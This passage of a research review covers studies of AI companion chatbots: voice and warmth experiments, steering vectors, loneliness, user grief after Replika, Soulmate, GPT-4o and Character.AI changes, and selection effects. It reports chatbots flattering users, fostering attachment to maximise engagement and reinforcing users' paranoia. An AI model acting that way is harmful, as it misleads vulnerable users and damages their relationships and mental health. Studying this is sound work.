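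Fang and colleagues assigned people to text or voice at random, but then compared loneliness and dependence among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. Because the engaging voice itself made people spend more time, this compares somewhat different kinds of people and partly undoes the random assignment. For example, six minutes a day was typical with the engaging voice, but someone who typed to ChatGPT for that long was unusually keen for the text group. The firmest result is that people given the engaging voice used the chatbot about 42% longer than people given text, though some of that may only reflect how long it takes to listen to a reply.

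The psychological differences were small and went against the usual worry about human-like design. The largest was in dependence, which was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice than with text on a scale from 1 to 5. Text conversations were also more emotional. Fang and colleagues suggest that people who type can imagine whatever voice suits them. The advantages of voice faded among people who used it a lot, and heavy users of the neutral voice had more problematic use and spent less time with other people than heavy users of text. That last comparison is only suggestive because nobody was assigned to heavy use.

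The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the groups during the month, but Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both declines. The participants were also not much like devoted companion users. About 72% had never used a companion chatbot, and average use was 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the study required.

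In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a later analysis of the same trial, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that a month of daily chats made people more inclined to talk to AI, and less inclined to talk to humans, about personal matters, but only when the chats were personal. Yet people assigned to personal conversations had scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than those who could talk about anything, so preferring to discuss personal matters with a chatbot is evidently different from depending on it emotionally.

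### Chatbots that seek a relationship

The most direct test of companion-like design is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers adjusted how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Its behavior ranged from cold and formal to joking, expressing emotions, claiming experiences of its own and confiding in the user more and more.

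They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the internal activity of a language model in a chosen direction. If *h* is the activity at one layer of the model and *v* is the vector, the altered activity is:

*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

The researchers trained the vector *v* on pairs of warm and cold replies. They could then set the dose, λ, anywhere from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Written instructions can also adjust a chatbot's warmth, but a participant can often persuade the chatbot to ignore them. The vector was much harder to override in tests.

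In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up and 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to a version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned the dose, the topic (emotional subjects or British politics), and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and gradually took to the cold ones. But sadness at the end of each week's conversations was 6 points higher with the warm versions and grew faster. People who had used the warm versions also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from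 "liking", a pattern known from research on addiction.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were all highest at about λ = 0.5 rather than at the highest dose, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 sits at about 0.28. Since engagement and attachment peaked at about the same dose, a company that tunes its chatbot to be as engaging as possible could also come close to maximizing attachment without intending to.

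Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but its memory did not affect their well-being or how engaging they found it. This is some evidence against the view that memory is essential to a companion, though a month of short chats gives people much less shared history to lose than several years with Replika.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that about 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over the month while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. They calculate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version rather than a cold one. The figure is one in 11 for people who had a warm version and discussed emotional subjects, compared with people who did neither. Epidemiologists call this the "number needed to harm", which is a strong term for a pattern in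 questionnaire answers, since someone can be a little sad that a pleasant study is ending and be fine a week later.

At the end, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The moderately warm versions got the most goodbyes, but the coldest also got quite a few, so there was no clear overall difference between warm and cold. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions. Apparently, a chatbot that avoids attachment can still hurt people who try to be nice to it.

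Four weeks with a warm chatbot made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, and the margin of error rules out all but a very small average effect (at most about a twentieth of a standard deviation). People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, but no worse off than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that people who discussed emotional subjects missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm, though participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

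### Flattery

The steering vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. In tests by Kirk and colleagues, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. They used a narrower range with participants, but the warmer versions were probably still more sycophantic, so the trial does not show how much of the attachment came from warmth and how much from sycophancy.

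Other experiments directly varied whether the chatbot flattered people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants considered a conflict with another person and got a response from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic response were 28% less willing to repair the relationship when the conversation was hypothetical and 10% less willing when they chatted live. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

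One likely reason is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A survey of satisfied users would miss this risk, because the person harmed may be a partner or friend. But the researchers measured what people intended to do, and someone who feels vindicated at first may still apologise later.

### Relief from loneliness

Experiments have also produced the best evidence that companions help. In the week-long study by De Freitas and colleagues, people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, possibly because the researchers' daily check-ins made people feel cared for. The companion group was still clearly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days. The analysis excluded people who did not complete all seven days, including any who dropped out because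 they found the chats useless.

The relief did not build up from one day to the next. In his later review, De Freitas reports that a companion gave more relief than journaling or a chatbot designed for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The comparison with the task chatbot suggests that the warmth critics worry about is also part of what comforts people. He and his colleagues attribute most of the benefit to feeling heard.

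This is compatible with the British trial, in which Kirk and colleagues also found that people felt better immediately after talking to the warm versions. That benefit shrank over the month and did not show up in their general well-being.

Longer studies have found mixed results on lasting benefits. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented companion ended up with better well-being than students not given one, and felt more connected to their university. He also cites an experiment in which texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage.

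How much comfort people get also depends on whether they wanted to talk to an AI. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute chat. People rated the AI more highly than the human only if they had preferred the AI. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not participants had preferred it, so the difference in comfort came from the users' preferences rather than the AI's design.

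Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that contact with AI draws people away from human support. Going by their group sizes, though, about 68% of the people assigned to the AI had preferred an AI beforehand, as had about 62% of those assigned to a human. On balance, the AI group's preferences hardly changed, while the human group's shifted a long way towards humans. On these figures, five minutes with a sympathetic stranger influenced people's preferences more than talking to the AI did.

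### Longer use, dependence and injury

Experiments clearly show that design can lengthen use. A single line after a goodbye or an expressive voice keeps people talking longer, and Chai lengthened use in A/B tests on its own customers. The increases in the independent experiments were small, a minute or two at a time, and longer use is not harmful in itself. The farewell experiments come closest to showing harm, because participants stayed after saying they wanted to go.

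The evidence on dependence is good but limited to early signs. The British trial shows that a warmer chatbot makes ordinary people sadder to stop using it and keener to find another chatbot, even as they enjoy it less. It does not show that they lost sleep, skipped work or dropped their friends. The MIT and OpenAI trial found slightly less dependence with its more human-like voice, so "human-like" is too broad a description of the cause. Whether a chatbot expresses affection and confides in the user may matter more than whether it sounds like a person.

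None of these experiments has shown that a design choice injured anyone, but they were poorly suited to detecting such injuries. Participants in the British trial could press a button to report harm during any conversation, and they used it only for technical problems. With no reports of harm from 1,996 people, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670, or about 1,500 people in an app with a million users. The trial also used short, supervised conversations, and the people at greatest risk may not sign up for a study or may drop out.

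The experiments also left out unsolicited sexual messages and crisis warnings sent to people who are not in crisis. Researchers could not ethically expose people to sexual violence to test whether it causes nightmares. A company could instead reduce exposure by giving a random half of its customers a stricter check on messages the companion initiates, then compare complaints, cancellations and distress between the two groups.

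## What happened when companies changed the product

Researchers could hardly take away someone's companion of several years to study the effects, but companies sometimes do so when they replace a model, remove a feature or close an app. An app has nearly the same users the day after an update as the day before, so if many of them are suddenly distressed, their loneliness or attachment style may explain how severe the distress is but not why it began that day.

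Comparing users before and after a product change has two weaknesses. Without a control group, something else that happened the same week could have caused any difference. Researchers also rarely have records of the same people's moods before and after the change. They usually have forum posts, and a change that angers people leads many to post who normally don't.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

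On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject".

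*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts that 3,784 users wrote in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Software labelled the tone of each post and searched for particular words.

| Measure | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
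| Posts with phrases such as "I want to die" or "PTSD" | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The number of negative posts per day rose sixfold, but people were posting four times as much, so the share of negative posts is a better guide. It rose from about 25% to 38% and stayed high for nearly a month. To check whether February is always gloomy, the researchers made the same comparison for 2022 and subtracted one change from the other:

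change in 2023 − change in 2022 = 11 − (−1) = 12 percentage points

The removal differed from an ordinary Replika update in June 2023 by 15 points, so the time of year and users' usual complaints about updates do not explain the difference well.

The evidence on mental health is weaker. Sixty-three posts is very few for an app that had about 2.5 million active users, and keyword searches also return posts that are not about the writer's own health. The researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious effects such as depression. In 34 of them, users explicitly described mental health struggles, and nearly all of these users blamed changes in Replika. The forum's moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines. Some users were almost certainly harmed, but the posts cannot show how many.

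De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit comparison cannot establish causation, so they also ran experiments. In one, 320 companion app users imagined an update. The researchers randomly assigned them to read either that their companion was unchanged or that it had become cold and rejected them. Some also read that they could return to the old version. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn.

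| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

Imagining a cold companion greatly increased the expected mourning. The option to return helped, but it slightly worried people whose companion had not changed, perhaps because it made them suspect that something had. In another experiment, people expected to mourn even after an improvement that let the companion be in love with more than 600 other users at once. Their expected mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 for no change. All these people were predicting their feelings about a made-up update, and they might feel differently after a real one.

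Replika restored the feature on 24 March for users who had joined before February. Its chief executive said that the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

Removing erotic role-play probably protected other customers, since complaints of sexual harassment by the app fell afterwards. Leaving the app unchanged would not have helped them or the minors the Italian authority was concerned about. But the customers who missed the role-play were mostly not the ones who had never wanted it, so letting each user turn it on or off would have served both groups better than one rule for everybody. This would have helped only if the setting worked, and many reviewers had complained that Replika ignored its settings.

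### Soulmate closes

Some disappointed Replika users moved to a rival app called Soulmate, Futurism reported. Soulmate closed later in 2023 with about a week's notice. In the days around the shutdown, 58 users answered open-ended questions from Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University. Most described the loss as a death or as something like one.

"I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," one man said of his companion, Anne, in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* Banks said the users knew the chatbot was not a person but still considered their feelings real. A few were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University.

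How Soulmate users coped when the app closed depended partly on what they thought the companion was. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises Banks's finding that people who thought of the companion as a personality that could move to another app tried to recreate it there, while those who thought it belonged to Soulmate grieved for it as irretrievably dead. One woman asked her companion whether she should recreate him elsewhere. The chatbot told her not to, and she held a farewell ritual the day before the app closed.

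Unlike Replika's customers, these users had time to say goodbye, and their companions had not suddenly rejected them. Many still grieved deeply, so suddenness and rejection cannot be the only causes of such distress. However, the participants volunteered after learning that the app was closing, so Banks had no measure of how they had felt before. People who hardly cared also had little reason to take part.

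### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, it restored GPT-4o as an option within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

OpenAI's stated reasons for the retirement were product consolidation and better customization, according to Eom and colleagues. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI had also described GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". Some users suspected that the real motive was money, and one asked others not to hate GPT-5 because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy". Running fewer models usually saves money, so the suspicion is reasonable, but the posts contain no evidence about OpenAI's costs. The safety argument also had some support, since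 the clinicians who compared the models for OpenAI had found far fewer undesired answers about self-harm from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a named companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had lost a partner in a creative business. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found the same mixture in Japanese and English comments, quoting a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and an English speaker who thought the new version was worse at reasoning.

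Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Among posts that used words such as "forced", 16 of 31 (52%) made such claims, though this is a small sample. The two measures also overlap in meaning, since complaining that a company forced a change on users is close to making a claim about their rights. The result helps explain why users protested against the withdrawal more than why it hurt them.

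The protest continued after the first withdrawal. Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts, written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% for access, 12% for a fairer transition and only 1% for compensation or other redress. Wu labelled the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, and has so far checked only the labels for reasons against a human's, on 200 posts.

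Posting peaked around the February retirement, despite the notice. But this second withdrawal was final and the protesters had had six months to organise, so the peak doesn't prove that notice is useless. The accounts were also a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and the number of posts measures protest rather than distress.

OpenAI made the loss of GPT-4o harder for users in ways that had nothing to do with safety. At the launch of GPT-5, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff posted that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

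### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI introduced its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s as a safety measure. Teenagers had several weeks' warning and a limit on their chat time before the ban took full effect in November 2025, which gave them more preparation than Replika's customers had.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban a much-needed intervention but reports that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". The study covers endings of every kind, so it doesn't show how many teenagers were badly upset, how long they stayed upset, or whether they later slept more or saw more of their friends. Earlier posts by teenagers suggest that the effects would have varied, because when stricter filters made Character.AI dull, some used it less and others tried similar sites.

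Unlike the other changes, the ban gives researchers a comparison group. Users just under 18 lost open-ended chat while users just over 18 kept it, and the two groups are otherwise very similar. Researchers could compare their sleep, mood and use of other apps before and after November 2025. Mistakes in the company's age checks would make the comparison less accurate, and the older minors soon turned 18, but it would still be much better evidence than posts from the angriest users.

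### Dependence before the change

This distress may also reflect a problem the users already had. A policy paper by the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) says the risk from companions seems concentrated in heavy users, who are often vulnerable and isolated, and describes reactions to shutdowns as similar to withdrawal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests research on attachment supports interpreting #keep4o as grief rather than a rational judgment that the new model was less capable. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead users to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety problem.

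Users were attached to their companions before the changes. In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit felt closer to their companion than to a close human friend, though not as close as to a family member. Another 120 expected to mourn the loss of their companion less than that of a pet but more than that of a favourite app, car or brand. The researchers also found that people who had invested more in the app, judged by their subscriptions, mourned a change more. These participants came from fan communities and are unlikely to be typical, but the pattern fits the idea that prior attachment makes a change more painful.

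The change still matters even when users were already dependent. Replika's users could still chat all day in February 2023, so a lack of conversation was not what upset them. Some may have missed the sex more than the companion, but of 100 sad posts that researchers read, 40 linked the sadness to losing their Replika altogether. In the experiment with the cold companion, only chance made one group more dependent than another, and the cold version still produced much more expected mourning. The best reading is that attachment largely determines how much a change hurts, but the company decides whether and when to make it.

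The word "dependence" also covers several conditions. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, distinguish grief for a lost bond, reliance on a chatbot for support or daily coping, and use that resembles addiction, with preoccupation and loss of control. A person who only relies on a chatbot should accept any replacement that works as well, but a grieving person misses a particular chatbot. The user who wrote about Rui sounds like they are grieving. A user in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues seems to show both grief and addiction. This user kept rebuilding a companion from saved conversations and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

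Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) screened 977 records for *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* and found 14 relevant studies. They conclude only that altering or removing a companion "may be linked" to effects resembling a break-up or an unrecognised bereavement.

### Attachment, loss and the manner of the loss

Some harm comes from users' attachment to their companions and would continue even if companies never changed the product, as with the young woman who chatted all day and stopped studying for her exams.

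Losing an AI companion can hurt even when the user, not the company, ends the relationship. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who role-played a prince protected by a female knight. He uninstalled the app when he noticed that he was spending more and more time in that world. He may well have made the right choice, but he felt empty and broken afterwards, even though he knew that she was "just lines of code".

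Losing a companion hurts users more when it turns cold overnight, when nobody explains what happened, or when staff joke about it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues closely read about 800 posts and found more signs of closure when users had ended the relationship themselves. Having a choice may help, but people who choose to leave are probably also more ready to do so.

Their study also suggests that uncertainty makes the loss harder to get over. People who believed they could get the old companion back often kept trying to repair it, while those who considered it gone were more likely to reflect and move on. This can be reconciled with the experiment in which an option to return reduced mourning, because that option worked, while these users had only a vague hope. A company that has decided not to restore a companion should probably say so plainly.

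These distinctions matter most when the change is meant to protect people. If a companion is encouraging users to kill themselves, giving a month's notice would let that continue for another month. The company should act at once and accept that some users will grieve. A company that only wants to simplify its range of models has much less excuse for giving no warning.

### Notice, transfer and a way back

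Kelly and colleagues classify endings by whether the company planned them and whether it told users in advance. They also count it as an ending when a companion remains available but behaves very differently, which they call "zombie AI". For planned endings, they recommend gradually reducing use and helping people find other support. When there is no time for that, they say the app should at least explain what is happening and acknowledge that distress is a reasonable response. People at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts, should get earlier referrals and human help. Kelly and colleagues drew on how therapists end treatment to make these proposals, which are for mental health chatbots. They present no trial of them.

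*Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) follows an autistic businesswoman who lost her Replika companion to a faulty update. It proposes more specific rules, including 30 days' notice, the right to stay on an older version, exportable data, and grief support. Lai similarly suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

Companies can technically keep old versions available. OpenAI offers developers fixed, dated versions of its models, although by August 2026 it had not released such a version of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew. But an old version costs money to run and keeps its faults, including any tendency to flatter users or mishandle a crisis. Companies could reasonably decide access by the faults involved, letting adults keep an older writing style but withdrawing a model that gives dangerous answers.

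Exporting a companion's data helps only if the companion is still recognisable in the new app. In July 2026, new Chinese rules banned services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", Sixth Tone reported. Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion features the same day. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them, though the two apps' servers are not connected. Because both companies responded to the same rules on the same day, comparing their users would be a rare test of whether notice and transfer reduce distress. The comparison would be imperfect because users chose which app to use.

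In Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?*, De Freitas also recommends testing updates first on less invested users, such as those on free versions. This would catch some problems with little harm, but it could easily miss grief, which is strongest among the most invested users. Testing on a small group of long-term users who had agreed to it, and could return to the old version, would be more informative.

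Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose that designers plan from the start for how a user's relationship with a companion will end. In their prototypes, the companion looks like a cloud rather than a person, and it suggests saying goodbye once the user has, for example, contacted a friend despite social anxiety. The prototypes are meant to start discussion among designers, and the paper reports no test with users. Companies that sell subscriptions also have a reason not to build a companion that encourages customers to leave.

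## Surveys and the explanation from user psychology

When Replika removed erotic role-play, some customers asked for refunds and others wrote that they wanted to die. The company made the same change for everyone, so much of the difference in their reactions probably came from the customers' own lives. In its strongest form, the user-psychology explanation is that most of the harm linked to companions comes from such differences between users. People who are lonely, anxiously attached or mentally ill are more likely to seek out a companion, they use it more, and they do worse than other people for reasons that predate the app.

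If so, companion users would look unwell even if the apps were harmless. Suppose that 20% of adults are lonely, that 30% of lonely people use a companion compared with 10% of everyone else, and that the apps affect nobody's loneliness. About 43% of users would be lonely, compared with 16% of non-users. Researchers call this selection, to distinguish it from an effect of the apps.

### Who turns to a companion

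There is good evidence of selection. In the survey of 1,000 students who used Replika, 90% were lonely, far more than among comparable students, according to De Freitas. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) gave 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 a screening questionnaire for early signs of psychosis, such as fleeting hallucinations or a preoccupation with odd beliefs. The 28% who scored above the cut-off were no more likely than the rest to have tried generative AI. But among those who had tried it, 22.0% of the high scorers used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the others. The high scorers also had about three times the odds of regarding a chatbot as a therapist.

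Attachment could work in a similar way. Psychologists measure it in adults on two scales, anxiety about rejection and discomfort with closeness, according to *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026). A companion is always available and requires little in return, so it could appeal to people who score high on either scale.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed surveys of companion users, covered 1,131 American adults on Character.AI. People who used the app mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on well-being than people who used it mainly for something else. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, relationship status, and how long and how intensively people had used chatbots. The gap appears to be about half a point on a seven-point scale, and it is almost the same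 as the gap between single people and those with partners (0.47).

People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use Character.AI for companionship. This did not seem to make up for the missing human support, since people with small networks tended to have lower well-being whether or not they used the app this way. In a model that included network size, the gap in well-being between companionship users and others was only 0.22. That model left out intensity of use, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, but one would expect a smaller gap if having few people to turn to was part of the problem.

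Some of the users' troubles clearly began before they used the app. In the chat histories that 237 participants shared, one user told the chatbot that their foster parents had called them "bad", and asked whether it could be a "pretend parent". Even so, the gap was wider among companionship users who used the app more intensively or confided in it more. This could be because heavy use makes people worse off or because the unhappiest people use the app most heavily, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

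Some surveys of other groups find that companion users are better off. Older people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, particularly if they had little human contact, according to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. But among the companionship users, those more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese survey in which the link between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among very lonely people.

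*Beyond Frequency* linked using AI for companionship to very slightly more depressive symptoms among Chinese university students (a standardised coefficient of 0.039, where 0 means no link). The links were stronger for using AI for writing assistance (0.060) and programming (0.057). It seems unlikely that programming with AI makes students depressed, so these links may arise because students who are already struggling ask for more help.

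### Following people over time

Questioning the same people repeatedly helps to show which came first, the loneliness or the chatbot. Researchers can then estimate two equations:

loneliness next time = *a* × loneliness now + *b* × chatbot use now

chatbot use next time = *c* × chatbot use now + *d* × loneliness now

Selection makes *d* positive, because lonelier people go on to use chatbots more. An effect of the chatbot on loneliness appears in *b*. If the user-psychology explanation were complete, *b* would be zero.

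The best study of this kind is *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026). The researchers surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times in a year. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

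Folk and Dunn found selection on both of their measures of loneliness. People who felt more emotionally isolated, or less socially connected, tended to use chatbots more four months later. The evidence that chatbot use affects loneliness was less consistent, since greater use predicted more emotional isolation four months later but not lower social connection.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests a reason for the difference. Social connection is a fairly stable part of how people see themselves, so a chatbot is more likely to change a passing feeling of isolation. This is plausible, but the measure that showed an effect was a single question in an exploratory analysis, so the result could also be due to chance. Something else could also have raised both chatbot use and isolation. The researchers accounted for life events such as moves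 and break-ups, but these would not capture a gradual slide into depression.

In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also followed Character.AI users, for about a year. Of 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 completed the second. After controlling for initial well-being, the researchers found almost no direct link between how intensively people used the app at the start and their later well-being (β = −0.03). But people who were using it intensively at the second survey tended to have lower well-being, and they spent less time with other people in person (β = −0.17). The researchers interpret this as support for displacement, the idea that time with a chatbot replaces time with people.

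This is weaker evidence of an effect than Folk and Dunn's. The researchers measured current use, human contact and well-being in the same survey, and they had not measured human contact at the start. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and then started chatting more. The estimated loss of well-being through reduced human contact was also tiny, about a fiftieth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). The second survey was missing 63% of the original participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. The researchers adjusted for traits that predicted who came back, but could not know how the others had fared.

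Repeated surveys can also find opposite effects in the same people. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, feeling more supported by chatbots predicted less loneliness at the next survey, but it also predicted more anxiety about socialising, which in turn predicted more loneliness. A model meant to separate changes within each person from lasting differences between people did not converge on an answer. Some of the pattern could therefore come from students who are always both anxious and fond of chatbots.

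*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids selection effects by randomly assigning 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. However, 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the experiment is better evidence that people ask AI for everyday help instead of asking each other than that companion apps make their users lonely.

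Selection is well established, while an effect on loneliness is plausible but probably small on average. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, similarly says that dependence and displacement have been documented in some groups but not yet measured across the whole population. The effect may be different for severely lonely people, to whom the user-psychology explanation most applies. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody knows whether chatbots help or hurt them.

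### A loop between the user and the chatbot

People who emphasise users' troubles can also criticise the product. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) calls loneliness the "quiet engine" behind the popularity of companions, but also warns that they are built to agree. In *Technological folie à deux* (2026), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues explain how users' troubles and the chatbot's tendency to agree could work together. *Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

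In their account, a user tells a chatbot about a suspicion, and the chatbot tends to agree. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and expresses the suspicion more strongly. The stronger version becomes part of the conversation, which makes the chatbot more likely to agree again. The same process can strengthen a user's belief that the chatbot is the only one who understands them.

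Those more exposed to this include people with psychosis, who often form confident beliefs on little evidence, and isolated people, who have fewer friends who might disagree. But the chatbot's readiness to agree comes from its training, and Dohnány and colleagues describe the balance between encouraging companionship and keeping boundaries as partly a design choice. Three of the nine authors work for Microsoft or Google DeepMind, which both make chatbots.

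A simple model shows why the user and the chatbot both matter. Suppose a user voices a suspicion of strength 1, the chatbot returns a share *s* of it as agreement, and the user takes up a share *u* of that agreement. Each round then adds *su* times as much suspicion as the one before. As long as *su* is below 1, the total approaches:

1 + *su* + (*su*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *su*)

With invented values, the final strength of the suspicion would be:

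| | Chatbot returns 20% | Chatbot returns 80% |
|---|---|---|
| User takes up 50% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| User takes up 90% | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The more agreeable chatbot makes both users more suspicious, but it affects the second far more. That user would be much better off with a less agreeable chatbot, even if nothing about the user changed.

The direct evidence for the loop comes from simulations. Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o mini play a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, while another played the chatbot. In 300 conversations, paranoia in a chatbot message predicted paranoia in the simulated user's next message (β = 0.37), and vice versa (β = 0.45). This shows that two copies of a language model can increase each other's paranoia, but people may not respond the same way. The researchers had also instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

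Some chatbot users have gotten worse, but their cases are hard to interpret. Neuroscience News reported that researchers at Aarhus University found 38 cases in psychiatric patients' health records, including worsened delusions, mania and eating disorders. This count doesn't show how many patients used chatbots without trouble, or how many would have deteriorated anyway. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) notes that the diagnoses in most published cases are unknown, and objects to the comparison with a shared delusion because a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. That is a fair criticism of the name, but the loop only requires the chatbot to agree with the user.

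The account fits delusions and growing dependence better than the Nomi companion's fetish, which the user kept rejecting.

### When two causes produce one harm

It is tempting to ask what percentage of a harm comes from the app and what percentage from the user. But if the two act together, those percentages need not add up to 100. Suppose an app adds a feature, and the share of users who come to harm changes like this:

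| | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient users | 1% | 2% |
| Vulnerable users | 5% | 20% |

These figures are invented. Among 100 vulnerable users with the feature, 20 come to harm. If the company removed the feature, 5 would, which is 75% fewer. If the users kept the feature but were no longer vulnerable, 2 would, which is 90% fewer.

The two percentages add up to 165% because 14 of the 20 cases occur only when a vulnerable user has the feature. Removing either cause would prevent these cases, so they count towards both percentages. Of the other six, one would happen even to a resilient user without the feature, one needs only the feature, and four need only the vulnerability.

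Showing that a harmed user was vulnerable therefore does not rule out the design as a cause. In this example, vulnerability accounts for 90% of the harm to vulnerable users, and the feature still accounts for 75%. Conversely, if 5% of vulnerable users came to harm with or without the feature, the feature would not be to blame for their harm, even if it looked sinister.

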